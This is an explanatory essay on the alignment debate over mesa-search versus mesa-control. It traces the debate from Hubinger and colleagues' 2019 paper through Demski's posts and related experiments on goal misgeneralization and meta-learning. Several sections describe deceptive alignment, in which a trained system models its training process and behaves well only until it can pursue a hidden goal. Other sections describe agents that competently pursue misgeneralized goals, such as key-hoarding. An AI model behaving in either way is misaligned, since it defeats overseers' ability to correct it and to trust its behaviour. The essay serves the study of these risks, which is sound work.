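# Mesa-Search and Mesa-Control: Abram Demski's Distinction in Inner Alignment

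## What counted as an optimizer in 2019

Mesa-search and mesa-control are two ways a trained AI system could pursue a goal. In mesa-search, the system works through possible actions or plans internally and picks one that scores well. In mesa-control, it steers toward an outcome without comparing alternatives. The alignment researcher Abram Demski contrasted the two in an August 2020 post, but the argument behind them began in June 2019, over whether a neural network has to search to count as an optimizer and whether the search is what people should worry about.

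### Training and inner alignment

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each input, the network computes new layers of intermediate values, called activations, and then an output. The weights change only during training. Training usually uses gradient descent, an algorithm that scores the network's outputs, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the outputs are actions in an environment, such as a game, and the score is the reward those actions earn. The rule that maps observations to actions is called the policy.

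*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used in this debate. Gradient descent is the base optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and the base objective is whatever it scores the network on. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer (the paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") with its own mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, not one that a programmer wrote. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

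"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so an agent that tries to reach red things would earn the same reward as one that tries to reach doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, or it may navigate just as competently to the red objects. In the second case, its skill has carried over to the new maze but the intended objective has not.

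### Search as the test

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" (of outputs, plans, policies or similar) for elements that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". How well the system performs doesn't matter. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, even though gradient descent optimized them for low error. A planning program that predicts the results of candidate plans and picks the best one is an optimizer.

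Evan Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Applying it requires knowing which algorithm runs inside the network, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) acknowledges that this would be hard to establish. The paper therefore keeps a separate term, behavioural objective, for the goal that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. Everything has a behavioural objective, but the bottle cap's is only to behave like a bottle cap, which doesn't help predict anything.

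Hubinger and colleagues tied the definition to search because they were worried about systems that push the world in a coherent and unsafe direction, and they assumed that search would produce that coherence. They wrote in a footnote that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient", and much of the later debate is about those two questions.

### Why training might produce search

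The paper's best-known reason for expecting mesa-optimizers is compression. Base optimizers tend to favour simple solutions. Suppose the task is to output a path through one long, intricate maze. A network could store every turn, which takes a long description, or it could contain a general procedure for finding paths through mazes, which takes a fairly short one. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions strongly enough might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. Chess and Go show the same pattern on a larger scale, since one strategy (searching a tree of moves, guided by heuristics) works well from an enormous number of positions. Search offers no such compression when the data have no structure, as when a classifier has to memorize random noise.

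Variety in the environment pulls the same way, on a toy model in the same paper. The model measures optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. An environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has P bits to spend. To produce a network that can do x bits of optimizing for itself, on the spot, costs f(x) of them. The rest goes into tuning the policy directly and has to stretch over all N versions. Each version then receives

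(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the assumption is that training settles on the x that makes this largest. With a thousand versions, 500 bits of direct tuning are worth half a bit to each. A search procedure that costs 500 bits and contributes more than half a bit per version is the better buy, and the more versions there are, the easier that is to achieve.

Other pressures work against search. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search adds nothing there. A penalty on running time would favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. Gradient descent also moves by small steps, each of which should improve the score, but a search algorithm may be of little use until most of it is in place. "Risks from Learned Optimization" presented all this as theory, with no trained network as an example, and predicted mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of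 2019. The compression argument, which later critics attacked directly, shows only a pull toward short programs, and search is just one way for a program to be short.

### Annealing and the missile

Demski objected to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer almost as soon as they posted it. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things.

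Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights, gets a score for it, and repeats this many times before outputting one candidate. It can try any candidate at any time, a bad candidate wastes only computation, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which senses its target, steers in response, and flies only one path. An early wrong turn changes what later turns can achieve, and the missile can't get full information about how good its path was until it is too late to use it.

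Measuring how well each of them optimizes also works differently. For annealing, one can inspect the candidates and the scoring function, and compare the output with a random candidate. For the missile, one has to imagine paths it did not fly and decide what unguided flight would have looked like. One may also have to guess the goal, since a controller need not contain an explicit statement of it.

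Demski then lined up five things:

- A bottle cap has no sensors or moving parts to speak of.
- A thermostat has a sensor and a heater in a feedback loop. Real ones store the target temperature, but a device of this sort with many sensors and many corrections could lack any single place where the target is written down.
- A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target inside.
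- A guided missile adds a simple model of the world, to keep track of where the target is, and calculates its course from formulas. (Demski was not sure that real missiles work this way.)
- A chess program searches.

Under the 2019 definition, the chess program counts as an optimizer and the missile does not. This is an odd place to draw the line, because the missile, as Demski describes it, represents an objective within a model of the world and calculates how to reach it, yet the definition gives it no goal. He thought that things become agent-like "somewhere before this stage".

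The chess program is on both sides of his distinction. In a real game every move counts and none can be taken back, so the program is a controller. Between moves it considers many continuations and evaluates each, which is selection. Demski remarks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make it very powerful. The search happens in the program's model of the game, and the control happens in the game itself. If the model is wrong, a move that does well in the search may do badly in the game. A commenter on the post concluded that a system can search for good plans without optimizing anything in its actual environment. This bears on the part of the footnote about whether search is sufficient.

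### Objects or analyses

Could the distinction be made exact? Demski tried several candidates and found a counterexample to each of the main ones. Perfect feedback does not define selection, because gradient descent usually works from noisy scores and is still selection, while a thermostat with perfect readings is still a controller. He liked better the idea that selection is offline, so that only the end result matters, and control online, so that each step does. But natural selection goes on in the live world, and to him it was plainly selection. (One commenter thought it a poor example of selection for just that reason.)

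Demski ended by saying he suspected that selection and control are two kinds of analysis, and that most objects merely suit one better than the other. To call something a selection process is to claim that something inside it tries and scores options, while to call it a controller is to describe how it performs from outside. Either analysis can be applied to anything. Asking how a learning algorithm's final output will do on new data treats the algorithm as a controller, with only one chance in the real world. Looking for beliefs and goals inside a thermostat-like device treats its behaviour as a choice among options. Demski presented this view as something "one might argue" and said he was still somewhat confused.

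In the comments, an engineer argued that search is for people who do not yet know the answer. Nobody needs to try out heating schedules to heat a tub of water from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, because turning the heater on when the water is too cold and off when it is too hot is already the best policy. Demski replied that search does best in chess, which is the extreme case of a perfectly known situation. Both are right about their own examples, so the value of search depends on the task, but the examples don't show much about what gradient descent would find for a task between the two.

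### What happens on a strange input

One of the 2019 paper's co-authors, apparently Vladimir Mikulik, replied under *Selection vs Control* and agreed that selection and control were better thought of as two analyses. His own reason for basing the definition on search was that a searcher given a very different input will still select an output that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. If so, searchers would be the ones to keep competently pursuing the wrong thing outside training.

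He had "fairly low confidence in this argument". He wrote that a system might behave coherently over a very wide range of situations without any selection, and that a purely behavioural definition would be better because behaviour causes the damage. He and his co-authors had not managed to find one. He added that the vagueness of the concepts was his biggest worry about whether the concern over mesa-optimizers was legitimate.

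Demski agreed that the intuition pointed that way and that it was weak. He thought the main question was whether a controller with a simple goal could also be a simple program. The compression argument does not cover controllers, but something like the missile, with an explicit model of the world and an explicit objective in it, might still be compact if a formula gives the best policy. It would then keep its goal in unfamiliar situations for much the same reason a searcher does. Safety measures aimed at searchers might also fail to stop it. Even if a limit on processing power could rule out internal search, it would not affect a system that does not search. Demski was already using the term "mesa-controllers" in this exchange.

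The co-author doubted that control without search could handle complex tasks. He suspected that a missile would need some search to choose a good target for itself and evade countermeasures. But he also raised AlphaStar and OpenAI Five as evidence against his view, because they played the fairly complex video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 well with no search built into them. He did not know whether they had learned to search internally, though he doubted it. Demski thought the question might not be well posed without a clear line between sophisticated calculation and search.

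### Barnett's chests and keys

Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* challenged the definition using Hubinger and colleagues' own example of a mesa-optimizer, humans. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced brains that pursue other things. Barnett argued, however, that most of what people do involves no search against an explicit objective. In the comments, he estimated that the brain usually weighs three or four alternatives at most, and relies mostly on heuristics before that. If humans don't meet the definition but are dangerous anyway, the definition excludes systems it should cover.

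Barnett's other example was a game he had designed that September. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests, where each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns reward. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so "go to the nearest key" is a good rule. A feedforward network, which passes each input through its layers once and carries nothing over to the next step, could implement that rule as a simple heuristic. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would keep collecting keys it had no use for. That is an inner alignment failure, but it involves no mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition. Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which covers cases where a system behaves so badly outside training that complete failure would have been better. He also worried that the old term might lead researchers to develop tools for reading a network's explicit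 objective when it has none.

In response, Mikulik was happy to drop the claim that such agents are well described as optimizers, but he wanted to keep the claim that their goals, however described, generally differ from the reward. Rohin Shah replied to Mikulik that he feared readers of the paper would picture only a network with an explicit search algorithm and an explicit utility function, and would test their safety proposals only against that case. Hubinger stayed closer to the original position. He later told Mikulik that by "optimizer" he meant something that mechanistically implements search. He said that humans probably count but are not a central case, and that a bag of heuristics probably does not count unless it guides a planning process.

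Another commenter pointed out that a system can be a threat even if it searches only some of the time. A prisoner who spends twenty-three hours a day reading and socializing, and one hour carefully working on his escape, resembles an ordinary prisoner in most respects, but the prison's architect should plan for him as if he thought only about escaping. This answers Barnett's point about humans rather well, because it accepts that most behaviour is heuristic and still treats search as a concern. It doesn't address the keys example, where there may be no search at all.

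In 2019 the chests-and-keys game was only a proposal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) credited the idea to Barnett and ran the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained feedforward networks on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

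So the failure that Barnett described does happen. The experiment did not establish whether it happens without search, because it measured behaviour and did not identify which algorithm the networks had learned. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that a system can pursue the wrong goal without it. When Mikulik first saw the proposal, he doubted that key-collecting alone would be enough evidence of a mesa-optimizer if the policy was too simple.

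*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the game as a grid-world, with three keys and ten chests in the ordinary levels and ten keys and three chests in the revealing ones. Under standard training, the agents kept collecting too many keys until roughly a tenth of the training levels were revealing ones. The team also tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, which steers training toward mazes where a key-collector does badly. When they computed the best possible score exactly, their most flexible version of this method worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested. When they had to estimate that score from the agent's own past results, the method did worse in this game than standard training, because an agent that hoards keys rarely gets a high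 score on which to base the estimate.

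## The August 2020 post and the evidence behind it

In 2019, nobody in this argument could cite a trained network as an example. An apparent example emerged in August 2020, when Adam Scholl posted his notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick recalled that his group had used reinforcement learning to train a network on a series of related tasks, and that a second learning algorithm, which nobody had designed, had emerged inside it. Scholl listed three conditions for this: the system has memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights, and the tasks resemble one another. Scholl thought it was a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization and found it alarming. A reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, called it "crazy" that learning could continue after the weights were frozen. Demski's post grew out of this discussion.

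### What the DeepMind networks did

The paper behind the interview, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, is mainly about brains. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) and five co-authors proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. They supported this with simulations of a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. In most of the simulations, the network had 48 units. At each step it received an observation, its last action and the reward for that action, and it produced a new action and an estimate of future reward. After training the network, the researchers froze its weights and gave it new problems.

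The simplest problem was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. These probabilities changed with every episode, so the weights could not store which lever was better. The network tried both levers and gradually settled on the one that paid out more often, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. It settled faster when the researchers trained it on levers whose probabilities always added up to 1, because a bad result from one lever was then evidence that the other was better. Since the weights were fixed, the network had to hold what it learned about the levers in its activations. The details of this simulation come from an earlier paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

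Besides the bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues ran six other simulations, which much of the 2020 discussion overlooked. Three of them are relevant here.

In one experiment, the better lever stayed the same for 100 trials and then switched every 25, or these phases came in the reverse order. The researchers estimated from the network's choices how strongly each new result changed its preferences. This inner learning rate rose when the levers were unstable, as it does in people, which is evidence of a separate procedure. The inner rate was also orders of magnitude larger than 0.00005, the learning rate of the algorithm that had trained the weights. This is weaker evidence, because one rate measures steps in an estimate of reward and the other measures steps in the weights.

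Another experiment used the two-step task, in which the agent chooses between two actions. Each action leads to its own second stage 80 percent of the time and to the other action's stage the rest of the time. One stage gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If an action leads to its less likely stage and a reward follows, a "model-free" learner, which only associates actions with rewards, will repeat the action. A "model-based" learner, which uses knowledge of how the task works, will switch to the other action because it usually leads to the rewarding stage. The frozen network switched, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

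The third simulation copied an experiment the psychologist Harry Harlow ran on monkeys. The researchers showed the network two unfamiliar images six times, in shuffled positions, and always rewarded it for choosing the same one. They tested it on images not used in training. Of 50 networks, 14 reached the best possible performance, and those needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which image to choose.

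### Repeating the winner

Nevan Wichers objected that none of this had to be mesa-optimization. The network could be following a simple rule, such as choosing the image that has earned the most reward in the last ten steps nine times out of ten, and choosing at random otherwise. Following such a rule doesn't involve considering possible actions and scoring them against a goal. He added that the last reward is just another of the network's observations.

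He is right that a short rule is enough for the Harlow task. Wang and colleagues describe the monkeys' strategy in much the same way, as guessing the first time and then following the object that the result favours. The two-step task fits his suggestion less well, because repeating the winning action is wrong after an unusual transition, and the network did not repeat it. But a slightly longer rule gives the right answer. The planning algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for comparison tracks only the probability that the first of the two stages is the rich one, and a fixed rule could turn that number into a choice between the two actions.

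The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that researchers in the field thought these networks tracked the statistics a Bayes-optimal player needs, rather than repeating winning choices, which would take only one neuron and would not be optimal. A Bayes-optimal player starts with the right probabilities for each kind of problem, updates them correctly after every result, and acts as well as that information allows. The work gwern cited includes a theoretical paper by Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, which argues that training over many related tasks pushes a network with memory toward this behaviour.

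Two months after Demski's post, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. The researchers also tried to translate the internal states of each kind of agent into those of the other, and found that the translated states produced similar outputs. (The match between the states themselves is weaker evidence, since untrained networks often scored about as well on it.)

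This supports gwern against the simplest version of Wichers's rule, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence of search. For a bandit with win-or-lose rewards, the optimal player only has to remember how many times each lever has won and lost. Each win-loss record has a score that can be computed in advance, and the player pulls the lever with the higher score, which takes almost no search.

### Searchers, controllers and learners

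Demski took Wichers to be saying that nobody had shown the networks were searching, and that they might be controllers in the sense of Demski's 2019 distinction. They would then steer toward reward much as a thermostat steers toward a temperature. So Demski separated mesa-searchers from mesa-controllers. At first sight, he saw some reason to worry more about searchers than controllers, because searchers could model the world, including the process that trained them, and make sophisticated plans.

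He thought the DeepMind result was a serious argument against that reassurance. Unlike a thermostat-like bag of heuristics, whose behaviour is fixed, a mesa-learner has acquired its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, so it can adapt to new situations and come up with clever behaviour that its training never produced, whether or not it searches. The model-based behaviour in the two-step task also worried him, since a learner that builds models might in time model its overseers.

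Demski pointed out that reinforcement learning is a task, so it makes little sense to say that an agent has learned "reinforcement learning" inside itself. The empirical claim was only that the agent's performance kept improving after its weights were frozen.

### Why a second learner would appear

It is odd that training would produce a second learning algorithm inside the network when the researchers had already supplied a good one. Demski had two guesses about why. If rewards are rare, the outer algorithm learns slowly, and an inner one could speed up learning by creating a reward function with quicker feedback. Or the outer algorithm's learning rate might be too low or too rigid, and the inner one could adjust its own. He thought the second more likely.

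The experiments fit the second guess better too. In the bandit tasks, every pull of a lever gave a result, and the network received the real reward as an input, so it had little use for a substitute. The difference matters for inner alignment because a substitute reward function could differ from the real one.

Hubinger offered a third reason. The outer algorithm can only change the weights after the model has acted and the reward has come in. If the model needs to learn something during an episode to act well in it, it has to do that learning itself.

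Mikulik was not convinced, because a training algorithm can update the weights after every step, and he suspected that a recurrent network trained that way on bandits would still learn to learn. He explained this instead by arguing that weights are poorly suited to keeping a running tally. Gradient descent moves them in small local steps, and the weights that encode "left has won three times" may not be near those that encode "left has won four times". Activations can change directly from one count to the other. Hubinger replied with the example of a language model, which has to infer from the prompt what the writer is trying to do before it can predict the next word. Mikulik accepted this as learning in the everyday sense, but he didn't think it showed that a task requires an inner reinforcement-learning algorithm. He said the word "learning" was part of the problem and proposed doing without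 it.

gwern didn't see much of a puzzle. A specialized algorithm can be far more efficient than a general one, so a general algorithm that trains on one family of tasks will tend to produce a specialist. His example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, in which a general training algorithm produced a network that adapts quickly to many possible robot hands. The same network would be no use for playing Dota 2.

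### Is GPT-3 different?

gwern had also mentioned that frozen networks keep improving elsewhere, for instance in GPT-3. OpenAI had released the paper on this language model in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and then a new case to complete. They called this in-context learning, and it involves no change to the weights. On a trivia test, the model got 64.3 percent right with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with more. Larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones.

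Demski noticed that people called the DeepMind agents mesa-optimizers but rarely said the same about GPT-3. He considered four possible reasons for treating them differently.

The first is that predicting text sounds harmless, while reinforcement learning sounds like the pursuit of goals. Demski thought this was "completely spurious" because he saw no reason why an inner learner would be less agent-like in one case than in the other. Hubinger agreed, and said he had long thought language modelling met all the conditions for producing mesa-optimizers.

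The second reason is GPT-3's lack of recurrence. The DeepMind networks carried an internal state forward, and memory was one of the three conditions. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that carries no such state and works from the preceding text each time it predicts a token (a word or part of one). Demski answered that the lack of recurrence shouldn't count for much if GPT-3 can reconstruct what it has "learned" from the text at every step and get the same results.

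gwern went further and said that there is no real difference between a history and a recurrence. A recurrent state is a lossy summary of the history, so a large enough network that sees the whole history can compute whatever the state would have contained. With a window of only one token, GPT-3 couldn't learn in context at all.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that this is true only with unlimited computing power. She described a game in which a player announces a scrambled version of a secret string, using a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and later has to reveal the string. A recurrent network can choose a string at random and keep it in its internal state. A transformer has only the scrambled version in its history, and would have to unscramble it. Kosoy soon found a way around her own example. If the random bits arrive as part of the input,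 the transformer can read them again and recompute the string. She conceded that transformers are no worse than recurrent networks in this respect. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites experiments consistent with this, in which both kinds of network reached Bayes-optimal prediction. A commenter raised a more practical difference, which the exchange did not settle. A recurrent network controls what goes into its memory, while most of GPT-3's history comes from outside.

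### Learning about the weather

Demski's third reason was that a system can look as if it is learning when it only has a good model of the data. He imagined a world that is usually sunny and sometimes rainy. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a predictor learns that rule. If rain makes more rain likely, one rainy day improves its forecast for the next, which looks like learning from one example. If the patterns themselves drift over time, a good predictor has to keep working out which pattern currently holds, and it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm.

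Demski gave no numbers, but a simple case can supply them. Suppose the chance p that rain follows a rainy day is fixed but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If rain has followed in all n of the cases so far, the probability density for p is (n + 1)pⁿ. The forecast is the average value of p under that density:

∫₀¹ p · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 1/2 with no observations, 2/3 after one, 4/5 after three and 9/10 after eight. If rain follows rain nine times in ten, the forecaster has reached the right probability after eight examples. One dry day at that point would lower the forecast to 9/11.

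The rule stays the same as the counts change. A network with frozen weights could apply it, and someone who measured the network's performance would see steady improvement, even though the network doesn't search over actions and has no goal beyond prediction. Ortega and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictor over a mixture of possible sources averages their predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the data so far. Its predictions therefore adapt to new data while the formula stays fixed.

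Improvement with frozen weights isn't enough to establish mesa-optimization, in GPT-3 or in the DeepMind agents. Demski added that if the data is varied enough, learning one general way of adapting may be easier than learning every specific pattern, and he thought this might count as mesa-optimization. The weather example shows why it might not, since even a very general forecaster is still only forecasting.

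### Finding the task

The fourth reason concerns whether GPT-3 was learning at all. When its prompt contains examples of addition, it may only be recognizing that the text is about addition, which it can already do. This recognition is called task location. Brown and colleagues had left the question open, saying in a footnote that their terms covered both learning a new task and recognizing a familiar one.

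Demski took the argument from *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020). nostalgebraist distinguished knowing how to do a task from knowing that "we are doing it right now", and thought arithmetic was a bad test of in-context learning. OpenAI's researchers had given GPT-3 fifty correct sums before asking for another. After forty-nine sums, the fiftieth could rule out a perverse system in which "52" means 37 and everything else is normal, but a model that has learned real addition shouldn't need to rule that out. nostalgebraist also noted that on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, one example helped but further ones made little difference.

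He raised the strongest counterexample himself. Brown and colleagues had given GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and it had used them correctly in sentences. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the paper and was puzzled that they had tried it only six times. Even so, the model only had to pick up the meaning of one new word at a time, and its training data included countless texts in which people define words and then use them.

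Demski found the line between locating and learning very blurry. GPT-3 could write parodies of Harry Potter after a minimal demonstration. This was a new task in one sense, but the model relied heavily on what it had read and couldn't have learned to do the same in an alien language. Demski still thought the distinction was meaningful, and wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for a system with a general-purpose learning algorithm. He wrote that he had no idea whether the DeepMind agents met that standard.

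### What Demski took back

Rohin Shah made the sharpest criticism, under both posts, saying that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. When an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy has to depend on what it has seen so far. A bandit player can't see which lever is better, so a good policy must try them and remember the results. Training tends to find good policies, so Shah thought it unsurprising that it would find one like this. He compared it to a Pong-playing network that uses the ball's position.

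Shah then distinguished two claims that people were conflating. If "mesa-optimization" means that the weights encode a search algorithm, he thought the paper was "~zero evidence" for it, because good behaviour in the training environment is not enough to infer such an algorithm. If it means that a trained policy can learn without gradient descent, he couldn't imagine an intelligent system that didn't do this. Hubinger agreed that the paper provided no information about the networks' internal structure.

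Scholl objected that a parallel paper from OpenAI, *RL²* (2016), had trained a recurrent network to navigate mazes by sight, and he found it hard to see how a system could locate exits quickly and reliably without something like search. He also pointed out that Hubinger and his co-authors had themselves called these two lines of work the closest that existing research came to producing mesa-optimizers. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which algorithm the trained networks were running.

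Shah had only skimmed the paper and described it as a study of bandits, omitting its other tasks. His argument still covers them, because in each one the agent has to infer something important and hidden from what has happened. He allowed for caveats but was a little too quick to take success for granted, since 36 of the 50 networks on the Harlow task fell short of the best performance.

Demski edited his post in response, downgrading the result from significant evidence to a small amount of evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems. He admitted he hadn't read the paper to see exactly what the researchers did.

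He kept a broader claim, which he said came from thinking the issue through. He argued that there is a spectrum from just doing a task to learning how to learn, with the Pong player near one end. Training tightly constrains a system that only locates tasks, but it constrains a system that learns on the fly less, leaving it more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. He saw no reason why systems would stop moving further along this spectrum as they grew, and he now expected inner alignment problems to be common, having previously thought of them as a "black swan event". He also saw some good news in this, because problems that show up in moderately capable systems leave time to work on them.

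Shah found this reasonable and wondered how anyone could have thought otherwise. Another commenter, Vaniver, warned against taking much comfort from task location, because people who misunderstand how a system's existing knowledge generalizes can underestimate what it can do, even if it never learns anything new.

Demski's version still has a gap. He wrote that larger systems would become powerful mesa-learners "and hence, mesa-optimizers", but his weather example describes a learner that keeps improving at prediction without aiming at anything else. The inference holds only if what the system learns guides its choices toward some outcome. The DeepMind agents come closer to this than a forecaster does because they chose actions for reward, but they could do that through mesa-control alone.

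## Whether search makes a learned system more dangerous, 2020 to 2023

In August 2020, Demski briefly explained why he feared searchers more than controllers. His reason reflected an older worry that a trained system might deceive the people who train it.

### Planning around training

*Deceptive Alignment* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, described how that could happen. After enough training in varied environments, a mesa-optimizer may come to model the base objective and learn that gradient descent will modify it if it scores badly. If its own objective is different and extends beyond the current round of training, its best plan is to behave as its trainers want for now, so that its objective survives, and to pursue that objective later. This takes two things that a thermostat lacks but a searcher could have: a model of the world that includes the training process, and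 a way to work out the consequences of behaving well or badly.

Controllers that don't search may also be less worrying than searchers. A searcher with the wrong objective can work out how to achieve it while it is running, but a controller must already have learned its strategies, and it is hard to see why training would teach effective strategies for a goal it never rewarded.

### Would a demand for speed remove search?

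If search were the real danger, demanding extremely fast solutions might rule it out, as Demski suggested in the 2020 post. A faster program might use a stored table of the answers that a search would find.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had asked in *Open question* (2018) whether a minimal circuit, the smallest arrangement of logic gates that performs a task, could contain a malign inner optimizer. Hubinger answered in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that there is a natural task whose minimal circuit behaves deceptively if two conditions hold. The fastest way to do some set of natural tasks must be to run a machine-learning procedure that finds a good policy, and that procedure must produce deceptive behaviour on one task.

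Kosoy gave a different counterexample, in which a circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games and so contains the opponent. Demski first called this a case of control because he assumed that a minimal circuit would store the results of the opponent's search rather than run the search. Kosoy replied that running it doesn't require a large circuit, since a circuit of size O(t²) can simulate any computation that takes t steps (a tighter standard result gives O(t log t)).

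A lookup table needs a row for every possible input, or 2ⁿ rows for inputs of n bits. With n = 100, a search that takes n³ steps needs a circuit of roughly 10¹² gates, while the table has about 10³⁰ rows. If the search takes 2ⁿ steps, the two are about the same size, and if it takes 2 to the power n², the table is far smaller. Demski concluded that a minimal circuit will memorize only when the search takes more than exponential time. A minimal circuit could therefore still search in many cases, but the comparison assumes that it must match the search on every input, while a neural network only has to do well on inputs like those in its training.

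Demski returned to the subject in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He pointed out that textbook AI algorithms mostly exist to get useful results in less than exponential time where a naive method would need exponential time, so one should actively expect minimal circuits to contain them. He also considered Levin complexity, which adds a program's length in bits, ℓ, to the logarithm of its running time:

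ℓ + log₂ t

With a penalty of log₂ t for t steps, calculating b bits of an answer is better than storing them if the calculation takes fewer than about 2ᵇ steps, which is again an exponential limit. A larger penalty for time lowers the limit: with √t, calculating is better only if it takes fewer than about b² steps.

He doubted that a tighter limit would help. The human brain has the same maximum processing power for each thing it does, so its total work grows only in proportion to its output, and even a strict limit would allow that. A system that stays in service for years, such as an AI that controls traffic, could also spread a long and harmful calculation over those years.

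### Equal effects, equal concern

By then Demski had widened his definition of a mesa-controller. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) uses the term for anything that effectively steers toward an objective, whether or not it uses search.

Demski argued that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. This is hard to dispute, but people who aren't worried about controllers doubt that a controller would be equally effective at a goal it was never trained on. Demski replied that if they are right, controllers are just easier to guard against, which is no reason to leave them out of the inner alignment problem.

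He also argued against the doubt itself. Realistic networks compress their strategies rather than storing them one at a time, and a compressed strategy can work well in training but generalize wrongly elsewhere. The key-hoarding agents in Barnett's maze game fit this pattern. Demski added that a goal is useful to a system that doesn't search only if it simplifies the task. Similarly, engineers who want an agent to reach a certain square also reward it for moving closer, which speeds up learning but isn't quite what they want.

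Demski's last argument concerned deception. A controller that doesn't search can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to choose actions, as the missile in his 2019 post did. Training can then raise the score by improving the world-model while leaving the wrong goal in place, until the system knows enough to cooperate with training for its own ends. This removes one supposed difference between searchers and controllers. But it doesn't show that a controller using a formula instead of search could work out that cooperating now serves its goal later, and Demski gave no example of one that does.

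### Four ways to find 3

Demski also thought that search was too vague a concept for this purpose. He described a continuum from brute-force search through heuristic-guided search, efficient iterative methods, direct solution by calculus, and decision trees to lookup tables. He proposed including all of them rather than drawing a line. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post about what search inside a network might look like, similarly admitted that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

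The following illustration is not Demski's. The task is to find the x that makes (x − 3)² as small as possible.

- Trying every whole number from 0 to 10 produces eleven scores, and the lowest is at 3. To aim for 7, one replaces the scoring function with (x − 7)² and leaves everything else alone.
- Newton's method uses the slope and curvature at one guess to jump to a better one. At 0 the slope is −6 and the curvature is 2, so the first step lands on 0 − (−6)/2 = 3. This method accepts a new scoring function too, but one step is exact only for functions of this shape. For (x − 3)⁴, a single step from 0 reaches only 1.
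- Algebra shows that (x − a)² is smallest when x = a, so a program can return a without trying anything. Changing a to 7 redirects it immediately, but a function of a different shape may need a new formula.
- A lookup table contains the answer 3. It has no separate target, so someone has to work out the new answer elsewhere and write it in.

All four return 3, so nobody could tell which is which from that answer alone. The algebraic program is the interesting case because it does no search but has a target that people can read and change.

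### Goals, competence and myopia

For this reason, Demski took seriously the rival criterion of whether the system explicitly represents its objective. A system that doesn't may pick up a bad behavior as it generalizes from training, but there is little reason to expect its next bad behavior to serve the same goal. A system seems able to pursue one wrong goal consistently only if it has compressed its strategies around that goal. Demski still thought misaligned control was the general thing to prevent, but he allowed that a definition based on explicit goals might be the one that lets researchers build a successful theory.

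A commenter disagreed that mesa-optimization requires explicit values. The commenter argued that a single value could be spread over many interlocking heuristics with almost the same effect, as in people who hide what they value but still act on it. If so, looking for an explicit goal could miss the systems that matter.

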